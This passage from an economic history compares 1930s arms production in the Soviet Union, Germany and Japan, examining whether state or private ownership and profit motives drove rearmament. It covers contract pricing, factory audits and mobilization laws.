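The index fell by 28 per cent in 1935 because of an attempt to introduce new weapons and new ways of making them at the same time. The government had not decided to arm less, and its defense spending rose by half that year.

The head of the aircraft industry reported that his factories were introducing thirteen new types of aircraft in 1934 and 1935. The new models were harder to build and cost more. The army paid 56,400 rubles for an I-5 in 1934 and 86,000 for an I-16 in 1936. By the end of October 1935 the factories had delivered only 859 of the 1,334 aircraft due since January, and just one aircraft of the three most important new types. Arms factories were also supposed to adopt stricter standard drawings, known as Type B, so that parts from different plants would be interchangeable. By early September the artillery and ammunition industries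 had converted only 29 of 139 products, none of them completely.

Managers who had to choose between modernizing and meeting the year's output target usually had good reason to choose the target. The head of the defense industry telegraphed one factory director to use the old drawings if the new ones were not ready. The army obtained a copy of the telegram and sent it to Molotov as evidence against industry.

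The government responded by investing more. It had planned to cut investment in the arms factories in 1935, but investment that year was 19 per cent higher than in 1934. In 1936 investment rose by another 62 per cent, spending on military equipment doubled, and the number of weapons bought rose by 62 per cent. Davies and Harrison treat 1936 as the start of a new phase, in which rapid rearmament became intense mobilization.

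These changes cast doubt on the four delegations' view that competition between private makers led to ever more powerful weapons. The Soviet state owned all its design offices, yet it made them compete for the army's approval, as Barber and colleagues describe, because the army wanted better weapons.

### What the factories bargained for

The factories' main dispute with the army was over money. The official rule set a weapon's price at its planned cost plus 3 per cent. The army wanted fixed-price contracts, in which the price is set in advance and the maker keeps any savings. But factories delayed sending in their cost figures or, citing secrecy, refused to show them to army officers, so the two sides often signed contracts at provisional prices. The final price then covered whatever the factory had spent. Harrison and Simonov point out that this was in effect a cost-plus contract, which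 pays the maker's costs and adds a profit.

Some factories charged far more than their costs. A party investigation in 1935 found that V-10, a chemical agent or explosive, cost at most 70,000 rubles a ton to make and sold to the army for 123,900. In December 1931 Mikhail Tukhachevskii, the Red Army's chief of armament, complained to Molotov that industry wanted to charge the army for all of industry's own defective work and production difficulties.

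Harrison and Markevich explain the managers' aim with an equation. If the army has a fixed budget *V* and the average price of a weapon is *P*, it can buy *Q* = *V*/*P* weapons. A factory that raises its price by a quarter can deliver a fifth fewer weapons for the same money. Managers could not keep the profits as private owners could, but higher prices helped them meet output targets set in rubles and let them do less work for the same money.

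Factories could also save effort by lowering quality. In 1931 the army's checks led to the rejection of more than half of all shells and rifle cartridges. The army had begun posting inspectors in the factories in 1930, with the right to refuse defective weapons, and by 1940 it had more than 20,000 of them. Some managers paid inspectors bonuses that grew with the number of weapons they accepted, until a 1934 rule forbade rewards from industry. Managers then offered apartments, furniture and cars, which Voroshilov banned in 1938. Factories could also sell some rejected weapons elsewhere, and because of shortages these sometimes fetched more than the official price of good ones.

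The Soviet factories therefore cheated their customer much as the critics said private arms makers did, but they were less interested in larger orders. Military work brought better supplies and higher status but also close supervision, and many managers tried to avoid it. Harrison and Simonov found that the yearly negotiations dragged on through January and February partly because the army struggled to find willing suppliers, and that in 1935 the navy had to drop some items because industry refused to make them. Refusal was often an opening move in the bargaining, but a private arms dealer like Zaharoff would have been unlikely to try it.

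### What set the pace

If the factories did not push for more arms, the demand had to come from Stalin, his colleagues or the army. Barber and colleagues trace the main decisions to the second half of the 1920s. A "war alarm" in 1927 raised tension, but Soviet leaders were preparing for a war some years away, which they thought others would start. They also wanted to be able to exploit any chance to expand or spread revolution. They had concluded from the First World War that industrial output decides wars, so they wanted the capacity to make weapons in quantity. Under the first five-year plan, for 1928 to 1932, defense's share was even supposed to fall.

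Weapons purchases then quadrupled between 1930 and 1932, before Hitler was in power. Part of the increase was a response to Japan, whose army began to occupy Manchuria, on the Soviet border, in September 1931. Soviet purchases more than doubled the following year. But they had already nearly doubled in 1931, and the Red Army would have placed most of that year's orders before the invasion. The first part of the buildup therefore came from a general fear of the capitalist powers and a long-term plan, at a time when the country had no immediate enemy.

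The surge of 1936 looks much more like an arms race. In 1935 Germany introduced conscription, Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), and Germany and Japan seemed to be forming an alliance. In December Litvinov warned Stalin that Hjalmar Schacht, Germany's economics minister, had privately told a French banker that Germany meant to divide Soviet Ukraine with Poland. The Soviet government enlarged the army, lowered the conscription age and greatly increased its arms spending the next year.

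The Soviet government also warned the public about German rearmament. On 31 March 1935 Pravda, the party's newspaper, printed an alarming account of it that Tukhachevskii had written and Stalin had edited. A government that owned both the arms plants and the press was thus spreading alarm about a foreign power's arms, as critics accused private arms firms of doing, although Germany really was rearming.

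Historians disagree about how much influence the army had. Tukhachevskii called for large arms programs throughout his career. In 1927, as chief of staff, he proposed that the army take over the defense industry. He resigned the next year, probably because the plan failed. Ziemke, in *Tukhachevskiy era*, argues that by November 1930 Tukhachevskii's supporters in the Politburo were too strong for Stalin to ignore, because two of his oldest patrons, Valerian Kuybyshev and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, ran the economy. Barber and colleagues hold that Stalin kept complete authority over rearmament and that leading soldiers always had little influence. Stalin had Tukhachevskii executed in 1937, just before arms purchases rose almost threefold, so that increase, at least, did not depend on him.

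The army and industry might also have joined forces to win more money. Harrison (2001), in *Soviet Industry and the Red Army Under Stalin*, found that each pressed for resources but found no evidence that they did so together. He explains this with a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating. Each side can propose a high or a low plan for weapons, and Harrison assigns a payoff to each result:

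| | Army proposes high | Army proposes low |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry proposes high** | Industry 1, army 1 | Industry −1, army 2 |
| **Industry proposes low** | Industry 2, army −1 | Industry 0, army 0 |

If the army and industry both propose high plans, they gain at the expense of Stalin's other aims. If only the army proposes a high plan, it has plenty of money but few weapons to buy, so industry can raise prices and cut quality. If only industry does, the army can choose among the weapons on offer and force prices down. Each side earns one point more from a low proposal than from a high one, whatever the other does, so neither can trust the other to keep a bargain.

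Harrison chose the payoffs as illustrations and did not measure them, and the game does not describe Tukhachevskii well, since he always asked for more. But if it describes most officials, neither the buyer nor the maker had much reason to push for a larger arms program, so the push must have come mainly from the top.

Scholars also disagree about how far the whole economy served war. Samuelson (2000), in *Plans for Stalin's war machine*, presents Stalin's concentration on heavy industry as openly meant to strengthen defense. Barber and colleagues accept that war preparation was one motive but think it cannot explain the whole transformation, which also served the leaders' civilian goals. If steelworks and tractor factories count as preparation for war, the Soviet Union began to rearm in the late 1920s, when its weapons purchases were still small.

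Harrison doubts that heavy military spending is evidence of a lobby. In 1937 Germany spent a far larger share of its income on arms than the Soviet Union did, and Soviet military spending was probably only half of Germany's in real terms. He also cites the economist Michelle Garfinkel, who argues that rulers who expect to stay in power have more reason to pay for long-term security than politicians who may soon lose an election. On that view, dictatorship could explain some of the Soviet military spending, regardless of who owned the factories.

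The Soviet record is strong evidence against the strong version of the profit-motive theory, which says that states would not race without private arms makers. The reply that private makers abroad had stirred up the threat is weak in the case of Japan, the nearest threat in the early 1930s, because its government said it owned most of the country's arms plants. As a single case, the Soviet record provides little evidence for or against Attlee's moderate version.

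### Arms for Spain and tanks from Britain

The Soviet Union supplied arms abroad even though the state monopolised foreign trade and no arms salesman could seek customers on his own account. Under the export version of the theory, this monopoly should have reduced sales. From the autumn of 1936 the Soviet government sent aircraft, tanks and guns to the Spanish Republic, which paid largely in gold, for its civil war against General Franco, whom Germany and Italy were arming. From 1937 it also armed China against Japan.

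State ownership therefore did not keep Soviet weapons out of foreign wars or stop the Soviet government from taking payment for them. Unlike Zaharoff, the Soviet government armed only one side in Spain, and it did so for political reasons. State ownership may have prevented sales to both sides, but arming one side still added weapons to the war.

The deliveries were probably too small to change the overall picture of Soviet output. Davies and Harrison cite them as one reason the army's purchases could differ from production in a given year, but they doubt that the two differed much over the long run. In 1937, when the army's purchases rose by only 6 per cent, production may have grown somewhat faster.

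Soviet purchases abroad give more support to the export version of the claim. The Red Army turned to tanks because it feared war with Britain in 1927, yet it bought its first modern tanks from a British firm, Vickers-Armstrongs. Kilichenkov, in *Put the Screws to the Firm and Inquire persistently*, explains that British firms led the world in tanks, and that the economic crisis had forced the British government to cut military spending and pushed private companies to look for buyers abroad. After the first purchases, the Soviet side cared more about acquiring the technology and learning from British designs. Vickers did not need to stir up fear to make its sales, because the Soviet Union already feared Britain, but its search for buyers did help a state-owned industry to arm.

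## Was German rearmament the work of the state or of private firms?

Germany's arms industry was mostly private, but people often mistake it for a state-owned one, for several reasons. The ruling party called itself socialist, and its program and election manifestos regularly promised to nationalize private firms, as the economist Bel notes in *Against the mainstream*. The country also had a Four-Year Plan, run from 1936 by Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest associates, and the plan's best-known creation was a state steelworks named after him. By 1938, according to the historian Hayes in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, the state was rationing everything that industry needed for production.

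Owners still kept their profits under rationing, so for testing the theory that private profit drives arms races, Germany belongs mostly with the countries that relied on private industry. However, the state did own a large part of some branches, above all aircraft.

### Selling state holdings

In the mid-1930s the Nazi government sold several large holdings that the state had acquired during the Depression. According to Bel, no other Western capitalist country was systematically doing this. In 1932, the year before Hitler took power, the government had paid 364 per cent of market value for shares that gave it a majority stake in the United Steelworks, Germany's second-largest joint-stock company. A reorganization soon after he took office cut that stake from 52 per cent to less than 25 per cent, too little under German law to give the state any special say in running the company. The state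 then sold the rest.

| Company | Business | Years of sale | Value of shares sold (million reichsmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresdner Bank | Banking | 1936–37 | 141 |
| United Steelworks | Steel and coal | 1936 | About 100 |
| Commerzbank | Banking | 1936–37 | 57 |
| Deutsche Bank | Banking | 1935–37 | 50 |
| Hamburg-Südamerika | Shipping | 1936 | 8.2 |
| Vereinigte Oberschlesische Hüttenwerke | Steel | 1937 | 6.75 |
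| Hansa | Shipping | 1937 | 5 |
| Deschimag | Shipbuilding | 1936 | 3.6 |

Source: Bel

These sales total about 370 million reichsmarks, two thirds of it from banks. The government's 1934–35 budget also provided for selling railway shares worth 224 million.

Bel thinks the government sold its holdings mainly to raise money for the treasury and to win support for itself and the Nazi party. In the published version of *Against the mainstream*, he attributes the treasury's shortage of money partly to the cost of rearmament. The government lost little control through the sales, at least over the banks, because a 1934 law let it supervise them tightly without owning them.

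### Junkers, Montan and the Reichswerke

While it was selling shares in banks and shipping lines, the state was acquiring or building plants it needed for war. The Junkers aircraft company was an early case. Hayes dates its forced sale to 1933, while Temin dates the takeover to 1934. By 1939 Junkers had 47,200 manual workers and was by far the largest of the seven aircraft makers whose accounts Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) examined in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*. The state owned at least part of Junkers, Arado, Heinkel and Weser, and by the study's figures these four had more than four fifths of the seven firms' manual workers and fixed assets in 1939.

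In 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, issued a decree forcing reluctant private companies to pay for a new firm, Brabag, that would make gasoline from lignite.

The army relied on what historians call the Montan scheme for explosives and ammunition, named after the state holding company that owned the plants. The army's ordnance office paid for a factory, and a private company such as the explosives maker Dynamit Nobel built it and set up a subsidiary to lease and run it. This was a form of government-owned, contractor-operated plant. The company risked little of its own capital on a factory that might have no customers in peacetime, and the army gained capacity that no private investor had reason to pay for.

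The sharpest conflict between the state and private firms was over steel. Göring wanted to make much more iron and steel from German ore, so that Germany would depend less on imports in a war. According to Donges, in *Economic Rationality and State-Owned Companies in Nazi Germany*, the private steel companies refused to invest because they thought the risk excessive. In 1937 Göring responded by ordering the construction of a state-owned steelworks, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, at Salzgitter. The state virtually confiscated the private companies' ore fields there. Hayes writes that the companies' resistance collapsed when Göring indicated that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on executives who opposed him.

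The state had sold its last shares in one large steel company, the United Steelworks, only a year before it set out to build a new one. It seems to have cared less about who owned German steel than about whether anyone would make the steel it wanted.

### How much of the money was the state's

The state's share of arms investment is hard to express as a single percentage. In *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'?* (2012), Scherner still described the statistics on German investment as fragmentary, which is one reason historians disagree about how far Germany had prepared for a long war. In *Nazi Germany's preparation for war* (2010), Scherner found that a spectacular boom in industrial investment began in 1936–37, mainly to broaden the industrial base for war.

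Company accounts make the state's part look smaller than it was. Budraß and colleagues note that aircraft firms often expanded by leasing plants from other firms or from the state, and that these plants did not appear on the firms' balance sheets. The state also let firms write off new machinery much faster than it wore out. According to Hayes, the tax on company profits rose by five percentage points a year, from 20 per cent in 1935 to 55 per cent in 1942, which implies a rate of 35 per cent in 1938. An extra write-off of one million reichsmarks that year therefore let a firm postpone 350,000 reichsmarks of tax and use the money in the meantime.

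The state could also take on risk by guaranteeing loans, which required no spending at first. The audits that Budraß and colleagues used came from a state-owned company that examined firms in which the state held shares or whose debts it guaranteed. This company audited ATG and Siebel, which are not on the study's list of partly state-owned firms, so the state had probably guaranteed loans to them. Investment without state money or guarantees may therefore have been the exception among the big aircraft makers.

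### How free were the private firms?

Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms in Nazi Germany still had ample room to decide what to produce and where to invest, despite rationing and licensing. Even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms several kinds of contract to choose from. Buchheim and Scherner disagree with an older view, held in various forms by Richard Overy and other historians, that state controls left private property with little substance.

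The choice of contract was mainly about who would bear the risk. A company that expected to sell a product in peacetime could build the plant with its own money and ask the state to guarantee its price or its sales. If it was less sure, it could ask for a subsidy. If it saw only a military use, it could lease a plant that the state had paid for. The state got most of what it wanted without taking over the companies, and the companies could turn down the worst risks.

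Buchheim and Scherner think the regime behaved this way partly because it believed that private property made firms more efficient. Hitler's views partly fit this explanation. In *The role of anti-capitalism in Hitler's world view*, Zitelmann (2022) argues that Hitler distrusted full nationalization because he thought it would end natural selection among businesses. From the mid-1930s, however, Hitler became increasingly convinced that a planned economy was superior, and he came to admire the Soviet system.

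Temin's description of Nazi Germany as a centrally planned economy with private owners is also open to dispute. According to the publisher's summary of *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, which Buchheim edited, the contributors generally found that firms remained highly autonomous and that the regime never created central planning. Hayes agrees that the regime improvised, but he considers the rest of Buchheim and Scherner's case a set of half-truths. He thinks they leave out the fear in which executives worked and the projects the state prevented.

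Hayes's best evidence that businessmen feared the regime is a memorandum of a meeting of leading coal and steel executives in October 1938. Göring had demanded that industry raise its export earnings by one billion reichsmarks in the coming year, and had threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole branches of business if it failed. Its author, apparently Ernst Poensgen of the United Steelworks, wrote that business had never "been in such danger as today". Hayes also reports that in 1939 the American managers of Opel, the car maker owned by General Motors, agreed to make parts for German bombers only to prevent a takeover by Junkers.

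Firms also worried that the state would set up competitors. When the chemical company IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibers, the state helped finance five regional firms to make them instead. A company that turned down a contract could therefore lose its market to state-backed competitors, even if it kept its factory.

The state could block a private firm's projects, as it did with the chemical company Degussa. In early 1939 Degussa asked for building permits and materials for two plants to make sodium and hydrogen peroxide, which were among its most important products. The official responsible refused until 1942, and Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in both products to competitors he favored. Most of the delay came during the war, but the first refusals came before it.

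The memorandum makes it hard to believe Buchheim and Scherner's suggestion that large firms simply ignored the threats. Hayes allows that their account may still fit smaller companies. Both sides, however, describe a government that used profit to get the weapons it wanted, which is the point that matters for the profit-motive theory. Hayes writes that the regime "both bridled and spurred the profit motive".

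### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

The aircraft industry is a detailed example of how the government used profit. Until spring 1937 the air ministry paid for aircraft through cost-plus contracts. In late 1936 procurement officials complained that manufacturers were doing nothing to save labor and were even trying to raise their labor costs, because their profit was a percentage of their costs. Since an outsider could not tell necessary from unnecessary costs, the ministry switched to fixed-price contracts.

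Suppose the ministry and a manufacturer both expect a bomber to cost 100,000 reichsmarks, an invented figure. Under a cost-plus contract, the ministry pays the actual cost plus 5 per cent, while under a fixed-price contract it pays 105,000 whatever the bomber costs. The ministry's fixed-price contracts also capped profit, at first at 10 per cent of sales, or 10,500 in this example.

| Actual cost of the bomber | Profit under cost-plus | Profit at a fixed price | Profit at a fixed price with the ceiling |
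|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 5,500 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 96,000 | 4,800 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 90,000 | 4,500 | 15,000 | 10,500 |

Under a cost-plus contract, the manufacturer earns more when the bomber costs more to build. Under a fixed-price contract, every 1,000 reichsmarks it saves adds 1,000 to its profit, until the cost falls to 94,500 and profit reaches the ceiling. Any further savings go to the state, so the manufacturer has little reason to keep cutting costs.

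When the ministry ordered a batch of aircraft, it set a price based on the cost of earlier batches, minus the savings it expected as the factory gained experience. It could then inspect the firm's books and use the latest costs to set the price of a later batch, which gave firms a reason to hide savings. Junkers faced three price cuts on one version of its Ju 88 bomber between 1940 and 1942, and Budraß and colleagues suspect that it held back some improvements until after a cut, when it needed them to restore its profit.

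Firms could also get around the system because the ministry still paid for prototypes and repairs on a cost-plus basis. A manufacturer could charge overheads from its regular production to a prototype and collect a percentage on them as well. The auditors found no clear case of this, though it would have been hard to detect. The ministry sometimes cut a price after the work was done. In 1940 it reduced Arado's operating profit from 13.5 to 9 per cent of sales. If firms expected such cuts, they had less reason to reduce their costs.

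### What the aircraft audits found

Budraß and colleagues asked whether Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, deserved the credit he usually receives for the rapid growth of German arms output afterward. They studied seven firms, about half of Germany's aircraft producers, using official audits for six and company files for Henschel. They found that the important changes in the aircraft industry had come before the war, with the fixed prices of 1937 and a 1938 decision to concentrate on a few types of aircraft.

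The main type was the Ju 88 bomber. Under Göring's 1938 program, Junkers made all its parts, including the engines, while other firms made wings, fuselages or tail units or assembled complete aircraft. Junkers directed the other firms' production decisions and organized their supplies of labor and materials, much as a government office would have done. Several of these firms resisted at first.

Longer production runs reduced the hours needed to build each aircraft, because factories gained experience. The air ministry had long understood this effect, because Wolfram von Richthofen, an officer who later headed its aircraft development, had measured it in his 1929 doctoral thesis. At Junkers the work needed for each ton of aircraft had fallen from 21,400 hours for the first aircraft of a series to 3,600 for the fiftieth. Three of the firms building the Ju 88 bomber needed an average of 100,000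 working hours for each one in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941.

Value added per manual worker at the seven firms grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 per cent in 1940, and by less than 4 per cent a year under Speer in 1942 and 1943. The 1938 and 1939 figures need some caution because they appear to rest mainly on smaller companies, as the audits listed for Junkers and Arado, the two largest firms, begin only in 1939. The changes in contracts and in aircraft types also came within about a year of each other at every firm, so the study cannot separate the effect of fixed prices from that of longer production runs.

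Budraß and colleagues think that managers learned more than workers did, because so many workers came and went. At Junkers, the number of employees who left in 1940 equaled a fifth of the year-end workforce. The German state had taken over Junkers, a private aircraft company, but its managers still had a profit motive to cut costs. In the early 1940s, a share of profits made up between 20 and 50 per cent of each board member's pay. Soviet managers also earned bonuses, but for meeting output targets.

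The aircraft makers gained a great deal from the expansion. At five of the firms for which figures exist, average monthly operating profits rose by half between 1938 and 1939. These companies had a clear interest in larger orders, but that does not show that they caused the orders.

### Who took the initiative?

Tim Mason, a British Marxist historian, gave the best-known answer in *The Primacy of Politics*, an essay published in German in 1966. He argued that from about 1936 the Nazi government made its main foreign and domestic policy decisions more and more independently of big business, and sometimes against its interests. Rearmament had made companies compete for contracts, workers and raw materials, so industry no longer had a common position to press on the government.

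Marxist historians in East Germany rejected this and saw the regime and the largest companies as partners with largely the same aims. They pointed to IG Farben, whose managers took leading posts in the Four-Year Plan. Hayes's account of Degussa lends them some support, since the official who blocked Degussa's new plants had once worked for IG Farben, which then overtook Degussa in sodium. But that case concerns which company got the work and does not show that IG Farben persuaded Hitler to rearm.

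The order of events favors Mason. The air ministry under Göring planned air rearmament from 1933, and firms then bargained over terms. In steel, the state wanted more capacity than private companies were willing to build, because they feared being left with plants that nobody would need later. The four delegations at Geneva would have predicted the opposite, since they thought a private owner always needs demand to keep growing. When the steel companies refused, the state built the works itself, so the plan did not depend on their desire for profit. If Germany had nationalized all its steelworks in 1933, it would have had the same plan, without private owners who could refuse to carry it out.

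Mason's phrase "primacy of politics" can be taken too far. In the 1930s the regime only occasionally took plants from industrialists who disobeyed, partly because contracts usually worked, and most companies accepted a guaranteed profit without threats from Göring. Mises Wire, a free-market site, emphasizes coercion instead. It treats the Salzgitter works as proof that the regime meant the "primacy of politics" seriously, and quotes Hitler telling Joseph Goebbels in February 1942 that industrialists who disobeyed would have to lose their plants.

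Some parts of industry did add their own pressure. In 1938 and 1939 both IG Farben and Degussa were spending so much on new plants that they risked running out of cash, and their chairmen tried to cut back. Hayes explains that they failed because division heads wanted to keep expanding and had the support of government or military offices. Degussa also could not control spending at its subsidiary Auergesellschaft, because the defense ministry was Auergesellschaft's customer and backed its managers. This is the best German evidence for Attlee's moderate version of the theory. An alliance between a supplier and its customer in the army can push up spending after rearmament has begun, although in these cases the managers were expanding against the wishes of their companies' leaders.

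Business also had ties to the Nazis before this. *Betting on Hitler*, by Ferguson and Voth, examines links between the party and the executives and supervisory boards of companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange in 1932–33. Companies with substantial links made up more than half of the exchange's market value, and the share prices of connected firms rose as the new regime took power. Investors evidently expected those firms to benefit. This does not show that the firms formed the links to win arms orders, or that they chose the policy that followed.

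Companies can be responsible for what they did without having caused the arms race. IG Farben agreed when the regime pressed it to build a synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz. Hayes thinks it would have refused the site if its leaders had not feared that doing so would endanger their monopoly on synthetic rubber.

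## What part did military arsenals play in Japan's rearmament?

The Japanese army and navy made many of their own weapons in arsenals run by their own officers, and ordered others from private companies. The German army, by contrast, bought most of its weapons from private firms. The Japanese army's plants in Tokyo, Osaka, Nagoya and Kokura made rifles, guns and shells, while naval yards such as Kure built warships. Among the private companies, Mitsubishi and Kawasaki built ships and aircraft, and Nakajima built aircraft. Mitsubishi was a zaibatsu, a family-controlled group with interests across banking, trade and industry.

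Japan told the League of Nations that its government owned most of its arms plants. This was true for the army's guns and shells in the early 1930s, less clearly true for warships, and false for aircraft.

### Who made what

The army opened its first arsenal at Osaka in 1870, when Japan had almost no private industry that could make modern weapons. Until the First World War the services gave private firms very little work. Kōketsu, in *Conflict and Compromise between the Military and Business in Making the Munitions Mobilization Law*, suggests that the reasons were secrecy, weak private technology and the difficulty of passing on manufacturing methods. According to Nagaura's Japanese study of the army's arsenals, *The Role of State-Owned Manufacturing in Military Supply*, the army turned to hastily built private factories for shells during the war with Russia in 1904–05, and the results left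 it distrustful of them.

During the First World War, businessmen rather than officers pressed to open arms production to private firms. They argued that military orders would give Japan's weak heavy industry capital, and that a stronger industry would support national defense. Western critics complained about this sort of lobbying, although the Japanese businessmen were mainly asking for a share of military spending. At first the army kept making its own weapons and gave private firms only small trial orders, so that they could help in a major war.

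The arrangement lasted into the early 1930s. The occupation of Manchuria from September 1931, the fighting at Shanghai in 1932 and the Rehe campaign of 1933 needed few extra troops, and the arsenals coped by hiring some workers and running their machines longer.

The record of output is weak after that. Nagaura gives percentages only for fiscal 1944, so they don't show how the shares changed from year to year between 1931 and 1941.

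| Army equipment, fiscal 1944 | Arsenals (per cent) | Private firms (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms | 63 | 37 |
| Artillery | 69 | 31 |
| Ammunition | 33 | 67 |
| Explosives and propellants | 94 | 6 |
| Special military vehicles | 97 | 3 |
| Trucks and other motor vehicles | 0 | 100 |
| Communications equipment | 9 | 91 |
| Optical and similar equipment | 15 | 85 |
| All weapons | 45 | 55 |

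Source: Nagaura

Even the 1944 figures are uncertain. The table gives private firms 55 per cent of the total, but Nagaura elsewhere puts their share at the end of the war at about 70 per cent by value, without reconciling the two. The arsenals' 97 per cent share of special vehicles is also hard to square with Mitsubishi's part in mass-producing tanks, which the same study describes. The shift toward private firms is clearer than its size. When war with China began in 1937, the army met its sudden need for ammunition mainly by turning to private factories, but it got more guns and rifles mainly by enlarging the arsenals. The first products it moved to private factories were those that were easiest to teach them to make.

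Aircraft production was different because the army had left design and construction largely to private firms since the mid-1920s and used its own plants mainly for repairs. The army set up an air arsenal in 1940, but it never caught up with Mitsubishi and Nakajima. The army's plants built about one aircraft for every nine that private firms built.

The navy's yards and the large private shipyards were about equally capable. Private yards received about 40 per cent of the orders (594 million of 1,484 million yen) under three naval building plans enacted between 1931 and 1941. People at the time gave much higher figures. Rear Admiral Miwa Hiroshi, an accounting officer, wrote that two thirds of the money for warships and related munitions reached the private sector in 1934, and in 1930 a shipyard manager put the private share of naval construction at 76 per cent. These figures probably include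 payments to private suppliers of steel and parts for ships the navy built itself. Both men also had reason to stress how much business gained from the navy.

Private shipyards came to depend more on the navy. Warships made up 35 per cent of the ships they completed in 1935–37 and 44 per cent in 1938–43.

### How the services trained their suppliers

Army officers designed many of the guns that private firms later made. Nambu Kijirō spent much of his career at the Tokyo arsenal and worked on many of the army's rifles and machine guns. He retired as a lieutenant general and founded a private gun company.

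The arsenals also taught smaller firms. Matsushita, in *The Osaka Artillery Arsenal and Osaka's Industrial Cluster*, found that the Osaka arsenal subcontracted metalwork to small factories with a good record and built up their skills to meet the demands of its new weapons. The founder of Daikin, now best known for air conditioners, learned his trade at the same arsenal, and his firm moved into ammunition and fuses as the army opened production to private makers. The navy sent engineers to medium-sized companies, helped them find capital and materials, and gave shipyards its blueprints. In January 1941 it cancelled many earlier contracts and assigned particular types of warship to particular yards, which let each one build the same type repeatedly.

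Japan's army and navy had trained many of the country's private arms firms because they wanted more production capacity for a long war. These firms could still lobby for orders later, but the services had helped create their interest in arms. Critics in Britain and the United States, by contrast, saw private firms as an outside influence on governments.

### Manchuria

In September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in southern Manchuria, began to seize the region without Tokyo's authorization. They wanted raw materials that Japan lacked. According to Maiolo's *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, they also wanted to build a centrally controlled arms complex there in response to the Soviet Union's first five-year plan. The jump in Soviet weapons purchases in 1932 was partly a response to Japan.

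Each side was therefore responding to the other, and both made their land weapons mainly in state plants. This is about as close as the 1930s came to an arms race between state-owned industries, though the Soviet plan covered far more than weapons and the officers had other reasons for wanting Manchuria.

The Kwantung Army also captured an arsenal at Mukden that the Chinese warlord Zhang Zuolin had set up to supply his own forces. The army did not keep it as a state plant, and in October 1932 it became a company with a nominal capital of 2 million yen, half from Mitsui's trading company and half from the Ōkura group, according to Hirai (2019), in *The Structure of Arms Production in "Manchukuo"*. Nagoya (2007), in *Arsenals in Manchuria and Their Lineage*, calls the company a joint venture between Japan and Manchukuo, the state that Japan set up in Manchuria, which does not quite match Hirai's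 account of its shareholders.

Officers soon planned a much larger arsenal. The second part of *The Structure of Arms Production in "Manchukuo"* (Hirai, 2020) describes a plan of February 1937, five months before the war with China, for an army arsenal in southern Manchuria. The Kwantung Army's commander was responsible for it, and the arsenal would absorb the Mukden works in wartime. Its monthly targets included 250,000 rounds for field and mountain guns, 25,000 for 15-centimeter howitzers and 10,000 bombs. It was meant to supply troops on the continent from nearby, so that not everything had to be shipped from Japan. The arsenal did not open until November 1940.

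Maiolo notes that the army's wider five-year plan for Manchurian industry also fell well short, partly because the war in China consumed the resources it needed. The shortfall is hard to measure in weapons. In *The Industry of "Manchukuo" in the 1930s*, Kazama (2007) points out that the official factory surveys left out Mukden and most other arms plants, so they understate Manchuria's output of machinery.

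### The war with China and the mobilization law

Military spending climbed after young army officers attempted a coup in February 1936. Imports rose with it, and by January 1937 the government had to ration foreign currency, according to Sawai's *The Wartime Planned Economy and Private Sector* (2010). Akira Hara's chapter *Japan*, in a book Harrison edited, dates the shift to a war economy only from the outbreak of full-scale fighting with China in July 1937.

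The army was not ready for war with China, which its mobilization plans did not cover. They provided for a war with the Soviet Union and a smaller campaign against the United States alongside the navy. The army planned to keep enough ammunition for one major battle and to rely on newly mobilized factories after that. Officials in charge of supply asked for industrial mobilization at once. The army minister and his senior staff refused, because they expected a short conflict and feared disrupting the economy, and the order came only in October.

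The army's arsenals made up the shortfall. In September 1937 they produced about two and a half times as much small-arms ammunition as a year earlier, in October more than three times as much, and in November about seven times as much. They could do this because they had many idle machines. Their workforce had fallen from about 32,000 to about 11,000 after the army shrank in the 1920s.

Japan was one of the governments at Geneva that objected that state plants would be hard to shrink, yet its own army had cut its arsenals by about two thirds. The cuts were easier because most of the workers had ordinary labor contracts and were not officials. The British Royal Commission had looked to private industry for the emergency reserve, but in Japan the state plants provided that reserve for the first months, and private makers took about a year to supply ammunition steadily. After that, Japan needed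 the private factories too.

Japan's legal powers to mobilize industry predated its war with China. In late 1917 an army officer who had studied the European war economies began drafting a plan to control industry. According to Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War*, the resulting bill proposed a central body, staffed by the army and navy, that would directly control factories making military goods. The Munitions Mobilization Law of 1918 let the state manage, use or expropriate private plants in wartime. Japan had not declared war on China, so in September 1937 the Diet, its parliament, passed a separate act to bring the law into force. Two other acts that month gave the government control over trade and new investment.

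Military supervisors began entering private arms factories in January 1938. By July 1940 the army controlled 359 of them, including 202 jointly with the navy. In March 1938 the Diet passed the National General Mobilization Law, which gave the government power over almost every part of the economy, including labor, prices, materials and dividends. Japan's private arms makers kept their owners but came under state direction.

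Companies at first disliked having officers in their factories, but once the war looked likely to last, they began to seek the army's control because it brought materials, money and workers.

### Officers, officials and firms

Much of the evidence shows officers pressing firms to expand and firms holding back. Satō Kenryō, who worked on industrial mobilization at the Army Ministry, recalled that managers had refused his requests to enlarge their weapons plants, telling him, "Bankruptcy will be unavoidable when the war comes to an end." Satō gave this account decades later and had reason to blame the companies. But Nagaura also finds that firms remembered the bankruptcies after the First World War and would not invest without a budget and a promise of compensation.

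Makers of machine tools, which arms factories needed to expand, gave similar answers at the time. The navy consulted the five leading makers about a 1938 law meant to enlarge their industry. One replied that it had already expanded as far as it could. The companies wanted the government to guarantee orders for 35 to 50 per cent of their capacity before they invested more. They did not object to military work, which paid well, but they did not want to own the factories when it stopped.

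The dispute over profits reached the cabinet in November 1938, when two ministers wanted to use the mobilization law to limit dividends and force banks to lend. Ikeda Shigeaki, a former head of Mitsui who was then minister of both finance and commerce, replied that the limits would discourage the expansion the government wanted. Satō, by then the army's spokesman, publicly attacked high dividends in prosperous industries. The two sides settled for a statement that companies already paying 10 per cent or more should not raise their dividends.

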